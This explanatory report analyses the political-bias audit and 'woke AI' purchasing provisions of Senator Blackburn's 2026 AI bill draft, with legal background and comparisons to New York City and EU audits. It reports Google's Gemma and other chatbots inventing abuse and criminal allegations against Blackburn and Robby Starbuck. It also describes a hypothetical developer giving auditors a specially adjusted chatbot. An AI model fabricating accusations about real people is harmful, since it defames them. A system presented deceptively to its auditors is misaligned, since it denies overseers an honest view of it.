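# The political bias and "woke AI" provisions of Senator Blackburn's 2026 AI bill draft

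## Where the provisions come from and where the draft stands

The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a proposed United States law on artificial intelligence. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released its 291-page text on 18 March 2026. It covers child safety, copyright, product liability and data centres, among other subjects, and two of its provisions concern political bias. Section 801, in Title VIII, would require the provider of a high-risk AI system to let an outside auditor check the system every year for viewpoint discrimination and for discrimination based on political affiliation. A system is high-risk if its use poses a significant risk to health, safety, rights or economic security. Section 1601, in Title XVI, would bar federal agencies from buying language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini) unless developers had built them to standards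 of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

Neither provision is law. Blackburn released the text as a discussion draft, which a member of Congress puts out for comment before formally introducing a bill. On 19 March, Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reported that the text still awaited introduction and referral to a committee. Her office published it as *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine Intelligence* (the full title is longer and spells out "TRUMP AMERICA AI"), and the cover page leaves the bill number and committee blank. The page also carries the stock phrase that Blackburn "introduced the following bill", and some accounts wrongly repeat this. *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026), from the law firm Fox Rothschild, says she introduced the Act on 18 March.

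### The four Cs and "woke AI"

Blackburn presents the draft as protection for what she calls the "4 Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities. Her office's accompanying press release, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has a heading for each. The section headed "Protecting Conservatives" lists only the audit duty and the purchasing rule.

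According to the release, the purchasing rule would write into statute President Trump's July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. "Woke" once meant alert to racial injustice; American conservatives now use it to express disapproval of progressive views on race, sex and gender. Blackburn does not define "woke AI", but she fairly clearly means models whose developers have tilted their answers towards progressive positions. The release contrasts it with models that are neutral and do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological biases". In an April op-ed on her office's website, *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she wrote that the rule would keep AI platforms focused on "truth, not political propaganda". Section 1601 comes closest to a definition when it rules out manipulation in favour of an "ideological dogma, such as diversity,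 equity, and inclusion".

The operative text is more neutral than the "woke AI" label. Neither section 801 nor section 1601 contains the words "woke" or "conservative", and section 1601 also calls for "nonpartisanship". Read literally, both provisions would also treat a bias to the right as a fault.

### How a developer's choices reach a model's answers

A language model is a very large set of numbers. Training begins with an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the computer adjusts the numbers to improve the prediction. After a huge number of rounds, the model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, including a party manifesto or a parody of one. To turn it into an assistant, the developer trains it further on sample answers and on ratings of the model's own answers. People or other models rate the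 answers, often using written guidelines, and the training makes the kind of answer they favour more likely. The developer can also place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation.

Politics can enter at each of these points. Someone decides which newspapers and forums go into the collection and what the filters remove. Someone also writes the guideline on whether a question about abortion gets an opinion, a survey of opinions or a polite refusal. None of these options is neutral, since even refusing is a choice. A model can also pick up a political lean that nobody intended, through the mix of writing on the web or the tastes of the raters. This matters for the draft because one of the standards in section 1601 concerns "intentionally coded" partisan judgments, while section 801 doesn't mention intent.

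The same process also causes a different fault, which engineers call hallucination. A model working from its training alone generates likely text without looking anything up, so it can produce a newspaper headline, a date and a web link for an event that never happened, as confidently as it describes real events.

### Gemma and the senator

The release justifies the audit requirement by citing a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures" in AI systems, but gives no example. The most likely background is Blackburn's quarrel with Google in the autumn of 2025.

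Gemma is a family of Google language models intended for software developers. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from Senator Blackburn's office, reports that she pressed a Google representative at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about fake news articles generated by Gemma, which linked her and the activist Robby Starbuck to false allegations of child abuse. She then found that Gemma also answered falsely when asked whether anyone had ever accused her of rape. Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* reported that Gemma answered yes and listed fake news articles in support. Gemma's answer, as quoted by Dallas Express, included the false claim that a state trooper, who did not exist, had accused her during one of her campaigns for the Tennessee State Senate.

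Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that this was "an act of defamation produced and distributed by a Google-owned AI model", not a harmless hallucination. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. According to Outlook Business's *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, Google explained that non-developers had been asking factual questions of a tool meant for developers. Developers could still use the model through its programming interface.

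That reply addressed the error but not the accusation of political bias, which was the part Blackburn cared about. In *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), published by her office on 3 November, she accused Google of "a long history of targeting, censoring, and smearing conservatives". The radio station WTMA reported that she cited Starbuck's experience alongside her own as part of a pattern of bias. On 21 November she sent Pichai a second letter, complaining that Google had not meaningfully answered the first.

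### Robby Starbuck's lawsuits

Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist who lives in Tennessee, is best known for campaigning against corporate diversity programmes. He has sued two companies over what their chatbots said about him. He first sued Meta, claiming that its AI had falsely put him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and, as *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* recounts, took him on as an adviser on "ideological and political bias" in its chatbot, although his complaint had been about a false statement of fact.

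Starbuck filed a larger suit against Google in the Delaware Superior Court on 22 October 2025, seeking $15 million. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams's opinion on Google's motion to dismiss, summarises the complaint, which lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025. They include invented accusations of sexual assault, an invented criminal record and four claims that he took part in the Capitol riot. Google does not argue that any of this is true. According to Brittain's *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (2025), it argues that Starbuck misused its tools to make them hallucinate and that he names nobody whom the outputs misled.

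The case depends heavily on what Google knew, because American libel law requires a public figure to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Starbuck says he repeatedly warned Google. He complained publicly in December 2023 that Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, had falsely tied him to a white supremacist, and a Google employee wrote to him the same day. He complained again in February 2024, and sent letters that reached the company's legal department in July and August 2025. All 22 outputs came after those letters.

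Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people with whom Google executives disagree politically. This claim is bolder, and it is the closest to Blackburn's. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called this theory of malice "sensational" in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026). The admission is weak evidence because a chatbot has no access to its builders' intentions and can generate a plausible confession whether or not it is true. Google made a related objection to another of these admissions, that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about Starbuck. It argued that he can hardly call the system unreliable about himself and then rely on what it says about Google.

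On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams denied Google's motion in full, so the suit can now go on to the exchange of evidence. Delaware lets a complaint proceed if recovery is "reasonably conceivable", a lower bar than the federal courts set. The judge had to take Starbuck's factual allegations as true at this stage, so the ruling does not establish them. Claims Journal (2026) noted that Adams identified the allegation of engineered bias as a new kind of question and left it undecided. There appears to have been no further ruling as of early December 2026.

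### Why a false statement is not the same thing as slant

Gemma's answer about Blackburn and the outputs about Starbuck are false statements of fact about named people. Anyone can check such statements against the record, a single one can do harm, and libel law already exists for them. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer treat the Starbuck case as a question of how that law applies when an AI system generates a made-up allegation.

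Political slant is a measurable lean in a model's outputs towards one side. Unlike defamation, it doesn't require a false statement or a particular target. It shows only when answers are compared, so no single answer proves much. For example, a model might write a warm poem about one president but decline to write one about another, or give the best case for one side of the gun debate and a grudging case for the other.

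If a model invented crimes for Republican senators far more often than for Democratic ones, the fabrications would be evidence of political bias. Showing this would require asking the same question many times about many politicians of both parties. A handful of false answers about two conservatives is not enough. Blackburn's phrase "bias against conservative figures" combines the complaints of fabrication and bias, but the draft treats them separately. The audit duty targets discrimination, so a model that libelled everybody equally might well pass. The purchasing rule requires truthful answers to factual questions, which more directly addresses what happened to Blackburn.

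### How the wording changed

Blackburn announced the Act in December 2025, three months before any bill text was available. Her office released a summary at the time, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. It promised "regular bias evaluations" of high-risk systems to prevent discrimination based on "protected characteristics, including political affiliation". In American law, "protected characteristics" usually means traits such as race, sex, religion, national origin, age and disability. Political affiliation is mostly absent from the federal list, so the December plan would have added it to an ordinary anti-discrimination audit.

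Section 801 of the March text names only viewpoint discrimination and discrimination based on political affiliation. Under the December description, an auditor reviewing a program that scores job applicants would have checked whether it marks down women or Black applicants, as well as Republicans. Under the March text, the yearly audit would have to check only for political bias. Civil rights law would still forbid the program to discriminate by race or sex.

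The March text is also broader than its own summary. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, which Senator Blackburn's office issued with the draft, mentions only political affiliation, while the bill also mentions "viewpoint discrimination." That term covers more, since a person can hold a view on abortion or immigration without belonging to any party. The purchasing rule seems to be a March addition, since none of the 26 sections in the December summary corresponds to it.

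The headings may keep some of the older conception. Title VIII is called "Bias Mitigation and Equity", a name that would suit an audit for race and sex discrimination but is odd in a bill that elsewhere gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its example of dogma. The bill's long title, which states its purpose, promises to "safeguard children, creators, communities and stop censorship". It names three of the four Cs but leaves out conservatives, though the words about censorship seem to stand in for them.

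Blackburn's op-ed of 27 April 2026 again described the audits in the December wording, "protected characteristics, including political affiliation". She or her staff probably reused old copy, though she may have meant to restore the broader audit. In the same op-ed, she promises individuals a federal right to sue companies that train AI on their data without consent, another item from December that the March summary no longer lists. Neither the March release nor the op-ed explains why the audit narrowed. Anyone working out what the draft would do has to rely on the March bill text.

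### The draft in December 2026

There is no sign that Blackburn has introduced the bill or released a revised text since March. *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, from the law firm Manatt, also describes the Act as not formally introduced. Blackburn never presented the March version as final. *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (Axios, 2026) reported that she had worked on it with the White House and expected negotiations to continue. The bill's size was another obstacle. Roll Call noted that several committees could claim jurisdiction, and that most of the separate bills folded into it had not reached committee debate and amendment. In late September, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the November elections was a modest one on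 electricity costs.

Blackburn is about to leave the Senate. Tennessee elected her governor on 3 November 2026, with 45.5 percent of the vote to 43 percent for the Democrat, Jerri Green, according to Skinner's *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit* (2026). She has to resign her Senate seat to become governor, but she has said she will keep it until she is sworn in. Bacallao explains in *Tennessee elects Blackburn as first female governor by thin margin* (2026) that this lets her choose her own interim successor. Motycka, in *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn's Senate Replacement*, gives 16 January as the inauguration date and expects her to resign moments before the ceremony. Her appointee would serve until the November 2028 election.

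Blackburn has little time to introduce the draft herself. The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses then. If she introduced the draft now, Congress would have about four weeks to pass it. If she waited for the new Congress, she could sponsor it for thirteen days before becoming governor in mid-January. A governor cannot introduce federal legislation, so the draft will then need another member of Congress to take it up. The person she appoints to her Senate seat is an obvious candidate, but would not be obliged to do so.

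## What the yearly audit would require, and of whom

Section 801 takes up less than five of the 291 pages of *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine Intelligence*, the March bill text. Providers of high-risk AI systems would need the yearly audit. Large organisations that work with AI would have to give all their staff yearly ethics training, whether or not they needed an audit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, would enforce both requirements.

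### Who is the provider?

Often one company trains an AI model, another builds a hiring or banking program on it, and a third uses that program on job applicants or customers. Section 801 places the audit duty on "each provider" but doesn't define "provider", and neither do the draft's general definitions.

American courts usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, and a provider is ordinarily someone who supplies a thing to others. That meaning fits the seller of a hiring program better than the employer who buys it. But it doesn't settle whether the provider is the seller or the company that trained the underlying model, since both supply something.

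Title VII of the draft, on product liability, has more precise terms. A "developer" designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and a "deployer" uses or operates one. These definitions apply only within Title VII. A court might infer that the drafters chose "provider" for section 801 because they meant a different party, but this inference would be weak because Blackburn assembled the draft largely from separately written bills. The European Union's AI Act also places duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, which roughly means whoever develops or commissions a system and then markets it or puts it to use under their own name. Blackburn's staff may have had that meaning in mind, although nothing in the text adopts it.

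Size makes no difference to the audit duty. A two-person start-up with a high-risk product would need the same yearly audit as Google.

### Which systems are high-risk?

Under section 801(d), a system is high-risk if, "due to its deployment context", it poses a significant risk to health, safety, rights or economic security. The text gives education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples, and ends with the words "as determined by the Federal Trade Commission".

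Deployment context means the setting in which people use a system, so the same model could be high-risk in a police department and not in a video game. A developer therefore cannot tell from the model alone whether the bill would require an audit.

The closing words about the FTC most naturally mean that no system counts as high-risk until the FTC decides that it does, so nobody would owe an audit until the agency acted. Section 801 sets no deadline for this decision and doesn't tell the FTC how to make it, whereas Title I, on chatbot safety, orders the agency to issue rules. The FTC could publish a list of covered uses. It could also decide case by case when it investigates a company, but then companies would have to guess whether their systems were covered. In January, when only the December outline was available, the law firm Jones Walker warned in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) that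 companies would have to judge for themselves whether their systems were high-risk, and might be liable if they judged wrongly. The March text solves this problem only if the FTC draws up a clear list.

A court would probably allow the agency some discretion. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, but it accepted that Congress can expressly leave a decision to an agency. The phrase "as determined by" looks like it does that. No court has considered the wording of section 801, so this conclusion is inferred from *Loper Bright* and is not settled.

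A program that scores job applicants is the easiest case, because employment is on the list of examples and a low score can keep someone from being hired. It is less clear whom to audit. If the vendor is the provider, one audit a year might cover a product that hundreds of employers use. But employers often adjust such programs, and an audit of the vendor's standard version would not find bias that an employer introduced, for example by setting the program to reward experience in certain advocacy groups.

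General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify, and they matter most here because Blackburn and Starbuck were complaining about chatbot-style answers. People ask ChatGPT and Gemini about medical symptoms, legal disputes and how to vote. One can argue that this poses a risk to health and rights, and that the four listed fields are only examples. The contrary argument rests on the word "context". In each listed field, an institution typically uses AI for a particular, consequential purpose, whereas a chatbot open to everybody has no particular purpose. If every possible use counted as its deployment context, almost any general-purpose system would be high-risk and the phrase would exclude very little. Section 801 also never uses the term "artificial intelligence chatbot", although section 2 of the bill defines it and Title I uses it to give chatbot developers a duty of care.

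The narrower reading fits the text slightly better, though the FTC could defend either. Commentators have been more confident, even though the text doesn't settle the question. AI CERTs' *America AI Act*, an article from a company that promotes AI certifications, says that "low-risk chatbots escape immediate auditor scrutiny". The Blaze's *The AI backlash is going viral* (2026) assumes that the audits would cover chatbots.

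Gemma, the model behind Blackburn's best-known complaint, might be even harder to bring under the audit requirement and might never be audited. Google meant it for software developers, not the public. Its false accusation against Blackburn harmed her reputation, which isn't on the list of protected interests unless "rights" includes the right not to be libelled.

Suppose a developer sells a bank access to its model through a programming interface, and the bank uses the model to help decide who gets a loan. Lending is not one of the listed examples, but refusing someone a loan can clearly affect their economic security, so the FTC could easily call this use high-risk. The bank's marketing department might use the same model to write advertisements, which would pose no such risk. If the developer is the provider, its duty depends on how the bank uses the model, which the bank may not disclose.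 If the bank is the provider, it must arrange an audit of the model without having seen how it was trained.

### How an audit would run

The provider would need an "independent" and "third-party" audit, which rules out using its own employees. Section 801 sets no other test of independence, so a consultancy that had helped design a system might try to audit it, as might a firm that earned most of its income from the provider. The provider would presumably choose and pay the auditor, as companies do for audits of their accounts.

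The auditor would then have to reach "a reasonable level of assurance". In auditing, reasonable assurance is high but not absolute confidence in a conclusion. Auditors do less work for limited assurance and report only that they noticed nothing wrong. An auditor of company accounts can give reasonable assurance because accounting standards specify how to record a sale or a debt. The auditor can also disregard errors too small to mislead anybody.

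An auditor under section 801 would have neither advantage. The audit is meant to detect "any" viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation, but the draft defines neither. It also makes no allowance for trivial differences, so on a strict reading the auditor would need high confidence of catching every instance. In practice, the auditor and the provider would probably agree on a definition in their contract, and the auditor would give assurance based on that definition. Two audits of similar systems could then measure quite different things.

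*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) illustrates the usual way to set audit criteria. Its auditors based their criteria for hiring tools on a New York City law, which requires at least a disparate impact analysis, a comparison of a tool's results across different groups. They added checks on governance and risk assessment, which they considered necessary for a rigorous analysis. Section 801 gives auditors much less to base their criteria on.

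#### Access to the system

The section's strongest provisions would require the provider to give the auditor all relevant information and material in its "possession, custody, or control", and access to all relevant networks, systems and assets. For a language model, this could include the training data, the instructions to the people who rated its answers, the system prompt and the model itself. Someone who can only type questions into a chatbot sees none of these. An auditor could use them to find out whether a political lean came from a deliberate guideline or from something nobody had noticed, although section 801 doesn't require the auditor to look for a cause.

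The provider would also have to disclose all relevant facts, and could not misrepresent any of them "expressly or by implication". A developer would break this rule if it gave the auditor a specially adjusted version of its chatbot and let the auditor believe it was the public one.

These duties bind only the provider. In the banking example, the bank has the loan records and the developer has the training data, and neither possesses or controls the other's. Section 801 doesn't oblige the company that isn't the provider to help, so the auditor might see only part of what produced a decision. The companies could agree in their contract to give the auditor both sets of data, if the bank had enough bargaining power to insist.

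#### Privacy and the limits on disclosure

When reporting, the provider must protect its users' privacy, including by aggregating data so that nobody could reasonably link it to a particular user. An auditor might therefore read real conversations while the report gives only totals.

Under another clause, nothing in the subsection requires disclosure that "will lead to material vulnerabilities" for users' privacy or the system's security, or that creates a significant risk of breaking federal or state law. Although the clause appears under a privacy heading, it covers the whole subsection, including the duty to cooperate. A provider could cite it to withhold its model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or its users' chat logs from the auditor. The word "will" means that a mere possibility of such vulnerabilities would not be enough. The section doesn't name anyone to settle a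 dispute over the clause during the audit.

#### The report to the FTC

The provider would have 180 days after the audit is complete to send the FTC "a report on the results". The provider writes this report, and section 801 doesn't require it to attach the auditor's own, so the FTC might receive only a company's summary of its auditor's findings. A misleading summary could get the company into trouble, but the agency would first have to suspect that something was missing.

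The results would also arrive slowly. Under section 1703, the duty takes effect 180 days after enactment. If a provider took a year to complete its first audit and used all the time allowed for reporting, the FTC would receive the results about two years after enactment. Developers replace their leading chatbots much faster than that, so a report could easily describe a model the company had already withdrawn.

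### Ethics training for everyone on the payroll

The training duty in section 801(b) applies to each "covered entity". Section 2 defines this as any person or organisation, including a federal agency, that develops, deploys or operates AI and meets at least one threshold set by the FTC. The draft suggests, for example, annual revenue above $500 million or processing the data of more than one million people a year, but the FTC could choose other thresholds.

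Covered entities would have to train "all personnel" every year on developing, using and deploying high-risk AI systems, following a standard curriculum from the FTC. The draft doesn't limit this duty to people who work with AI, or to organisations that have a high-risk system. If the FTC adopted the suggested revenue figure, a supermarket chain with a customer service chatbot would have to train its cashiers. A small app company with two million users would meet the data threshold, but a small vendor of résumé software might have to undergo the yearly audit without having to train its staff.

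The draft sets no deadline for the curriculum and specifies only its general subject, so the curriculum need not cover political bias. Fox Rothschild correctly says covered entities must train all personnel. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) incorrectly places the duty on "providers" and limits it to "relevant personnel", though that would be a more sensible rule.

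### What section 801 leaves out

Section 801 does not ban biased outputs or require providers to correct what an auditor finds. If an audit found that a hiring program marked down applicants who had volunteered for Republican campaigns, the provider could report this to the FTC, leave the program as it was, and still comply with the section. Some state or local laws might forbid the practice, regardless of the audit.

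The text also doesn't define how large a difference in the treatment of Republicans and Democrats would count as discrimination, or specify how to measure it. An auditor could test a chatbot with twenty questions or twenty thousand. No provision requires auditors to have any qualifications. The report goes only to the FTC, so the public might never see it. People could request it under the Freedom of Information Act, but that law exempts confidential commercial information.

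Jones Walker asked in January who would conduct the audits and by what methods. Two months later, the bill text answered neither question.

The duty could still have some effect. A company might quietly fix a bias rather than describe it to a federal regulator, and an auditor with full access might find faults that the company's engineers had missed. But this depends on the company's caution and the auditor's diligence, because section 801 does not require a thorough test or a remedy.

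Several published accounts describe a stricter law than the draft. AI CERTs reports that auditors would test for "political, racial, gender, and viewpoint discrimination" and would have to publish plans to fix what they found. Section 801 covers only the political kinds of discrimination and mentions no such plans. The race and gender tests may come from the broader December outline by Senator Blackburn's office. The AI CERTs article also describes the interval between audits as undefined, but the March text specifies yearly audits.

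The bill requires audits to "detect" discrimination based on political affiliation, but it does not ban chatbots from expressing bias. The Blaze wrongly reports that they would be "no longer allowed to express biases against conservative ideas and values". The mistake is understandable, since the March summary from Senator Blackburn's office describes the audits as a way "to prevent discrimination based on political affiliation". Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) correctly describes yearly third-party audits "to detect" the two kinds of discrimination.

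### Wording from the child safety title

Much of section 801 reuses language from the Kids Online Safety Act, a separate proposal to protect minors on social media that is included in Title IV of the draft. Section 415 of that title requires large platforms to publish a yearly report based on "an independent, third-party audit" with "a reasonable level of assurance". Both sections use almost identical wording for the duties to supply information, give access to systems and tell the auditor the truth, as well as for the privacy safeguards and the definition of de-identified data.

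Section 801 protects users' privacy when a provider is "issuing any report", a phrase copied from section 415. The phrase makes sense there because the reports are public, but it is odd for a document that a company sends to one agency.

Section 415 has several features that section 801 lacks:

| | Child safety audit (section 415) | Political bias audit (section 801) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Platforms mainly for user-generated content, with over 10 million monthly US users | Any provider of a high-risk AI system |
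| What the auditor must consider | Parents' and experts' views, minors' experiences, research, and the platform's recommendation systems | No instructions |
| FTC guidance for auditors | Within 18 months of enactment | None required |
| Where the report goes | A public website | The FTC |
| Response to problems | The report describes any planned measures and progress on earlier ones | No requirement |

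Even section 415 doesn't require a platform to fix everything an auditor criticises, but the platform must explain itself publicly. Section 415 may also be the source of the plans to correct bias that some accounts describe.

Section 801 uses only part of a fuller template that its drafters had available. They may have wanted a lighter duty, or they may have copied the general clauses and postponed the difficult ones. Child safety is also easier to audit, because an auditor can count how many minors use a parental control. An audit of political bias needs a standard for deciding whether a chatbot has treated two political opinions equally, and the drafters would have had to write one.

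### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City already requires yearly bias audits of some AI systems. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool.

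New York City requires the audit to calculate an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 1 for the men and 0.8 for the women. Federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method is harming a group. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so a tool with a ratio of 0.3 could still satisfy the audit requirement.

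Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching, and by early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. An industry report had found that over 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

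These numbers don't prove that employers broke the law on a large scale. Local Law 144 applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city takes this to mean that an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. A company whose recruiters consider the score alongside other factors can conclude that it doesn't need an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) counts only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

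Among the published audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. But published audits may not be typical, because employers with embarrassing results have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. Gerchick and colleagues also found that many applicants' sex or race was missing from the data. Depending on the missing values, tools that appeared to meet the 0.8 guideline could often have fallen below it.

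*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that even New York City's detailed rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some auditors have had trouble getting the data at all, according to earlier interviews that Gerchick and colleagues summarise. Section 801 would help with access by requiring the provider to open its systems, but it would give the auditor even more freedom than the city does to choose and interpret evidence.

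The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the responsible city department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

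Section 801 would improve on the New York system in some ways. A system could be high-risk even if a human made the final decision, and a federal agency, rather than the company, would determine which systems count. All reports would go to one place. Gerchick and colleagues had to search separate websites for the New York audits, and employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

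In other ways, section 801's audit would be looser than New York's. New York sets a formula and outsiders can read the results, so Wright, Gerchick and the Comptroller could show that the audits were scarce and often flawed. Under section 801, each auditor could use a different method, and the FTC might be the only reader. In that case, outsiders could not tell if FTC staff reviewed the reports as lightly as the city department did.

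### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has a stricter audit requirement. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors must have proven expertise and may not take a fee that depends on the result. They also may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the twelve months before the audit.

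Under the European system, each audit ends in an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures. The company then has a month to set out what it will do, and must justify rejecting any recommendation. It must also publish the audit report, with confidential material removed, within three months of receiving it. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so some conflicts of interest remain.

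European auditors check whether a platform has met specific duties in the Digital Services Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates and explaining its decisions to remove posts. Blackburn's draft, by contrast, requires high-risk systems to be audited for political bias but doesn't require them to be politically neutral. It requires neutrality only of language models that federal agencies buy.

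## What "viewpoint discrimination" could mean in an AI system

Senator Blackburn's draft does not define "viewpoint discrimination" or "discrimination based on political affiliation", but both phrases have meanings in American law. The first comes from cases about government restrictions on speech, and the second comes mainly from laws about jobs and services. Courts usually presume that when Congress uses an established legal term, it intends the settled meaning. An auditor would therefore have good reason to start with these meanings, though neither is easy to apply to a computer program.

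### The First Amendment meaning

The First Amendment limits what the government may do to private speech. A law is content-based if it restricts speech on a whole subject. It discriminates by viewpoint if it restricts only some opinions on that subject, and courts are even more hostile to such laws.

The standard definition of viewpoint discrimination comes from the Supreme Court's *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995). The government commits it when its reason for restricting speech is "the specific motivating ideology or the opinion or perspective of the speaker" (quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Viewpoint Discrimination*). The university used student fees to pay the printers of student publications, but it refused to pay for *Wide Awake*, a student newspaper with a Christian outlook, because the paper promoted a belief about a deity. The justices held, by five votes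 to four, that this was viewpoint discrimination. The dissenters objected that the university's rule excluded a whole class of views and so did not favour one side. The majority answered that silencing several voices skews a debate "in multiple ways".

The Supreme Court's *Matal v. Tam* (2017) went further. An Asian-American rock band called The Slants wanted to register its name as a trademark, but federal law barred registration of trademarks that disparaged people, institutions or beliefs. Justice Alito, writing for four justices, accepted that the law applied equally to trademarks that damned Democrats and those that damned Republicans. He still found viewpoint discrimination, because "giving offense is a viewpoint". Justice Kennedy, writing for another four justices, asked whether the government had singled out "a subset of messages for disfavor based on the views expressed". He concluded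 that it had, because the law allowed a flattering trademark but not an insulting one.

Thirteen days after Blackburn released her draft, the Supreme Court returned to viewpoint discrimination in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support it. Eight justices held that the law discriminated by viewpoint when the state applied it to a counsellor who only talked with her clients. In a concurrence reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Justice Kagan added that a law barring only supportive therapy would raise the same problem.

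All these cases concern governments. A private company that trains its chatbot to favour one party does not violate the First Amendment, so on a literal reading an audit of the chatbot would find no viewpoint discrimination. A court would probably assume that Congress intended the audit to have some effect, and would look for an analogy to these cases. No court has yet applied these precedents to a model's outputs, so any analogy is an extrapolation.

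Kennedy's question is the easiest to adapt. An auditor could pick a subject, such as immigration, and check whether the system disfavours some views on it. But the definition in *Rosenberger* depends on the reason for a restriction, and a model can pick up a lean from its training data without anyone intending it. Under Alito's reasoning in *Matal*, a ban on insults is itself viewpoint discrimination, so a chatbot that declines to write insults about politicians of any party would count as discriminating even if it refused Democrats and Republicans equally often. People who complain about political bias in AI rarely mean this kind of even-handed refusal.

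### Political affiliation in employment and civil rights law

"Political affiliation" usually means something narrower. Civil service law uses the term to help keep party patronage out of government jobs. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 calls for fair treatment of federal employees and applicants "without regard to political affiliation". The Constitution gives contractors related protection. According to the Wisconsin Legislature's notes on *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a government may not end a contract because the contractor refuses to support a party or its candidates.

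Those rules restrain governments, but most high-risk AI systems would come from private companies. A closer model is the District of Columbia's Human Rights Act, which also covers private businesses. The D.C. Office of Human Rights (2024) gives the Act's definition of political affiliation as "the state of belonging to or endorsing any political party".

The District of Columbia's highest court applied that definition strictly in *Blodgett v. University Club* (2007). A private club had expelled a member, partly for doing business on its premises with people who publicly expressed racist and antisemitic views. He claimed political discrimination, pointing to his association with a group called the National Alliance. The court ruled that expulsion for "political reasons" or "politics generally" was not enough. He had to show that the National Alliance was a political party, and he had no evidence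 that it was. For guidance on what a party is, the court looked to election laws, which describe an organisation that nominates candidates for the ballot.

ArentFox Schiff's *Even the DCHRA Has Its Limits* describes a later case in which a university suspended an employee named McCaskill. The court held that her stance on gay marriage was not a political affiliation either. By that reasoning, a hiring program that marked down Republican Party members would discriminate by affiliation, but one that marked down opponents of abortion would not. "Viewpoint discrimination" might cover the second program, which could be why the drafters used both phrases.

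The D.C. Act also covers a person's "actual or perceived" affiliation. The word "perceived" would matter for AI because a hiring program seldom has an applicant's party registration, but it might respond to a campaign job or student club that suggests a party affiliation. Section 801 does not specify whether a perceived affiliation counts.

### Four readings for AI

Even with both terms defined, an auditor would have to decide whose politics matter. The wording of section 801 could cover four kinds of unequal treatment:

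| Unequal treatment of | Example | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A chatbot gives fuller answers to people who mention that they are Democrats | Chatbots |
| People whom a decision concerns | A hiring program gives lower scores to Republican campaign volunteers | Decision tools |
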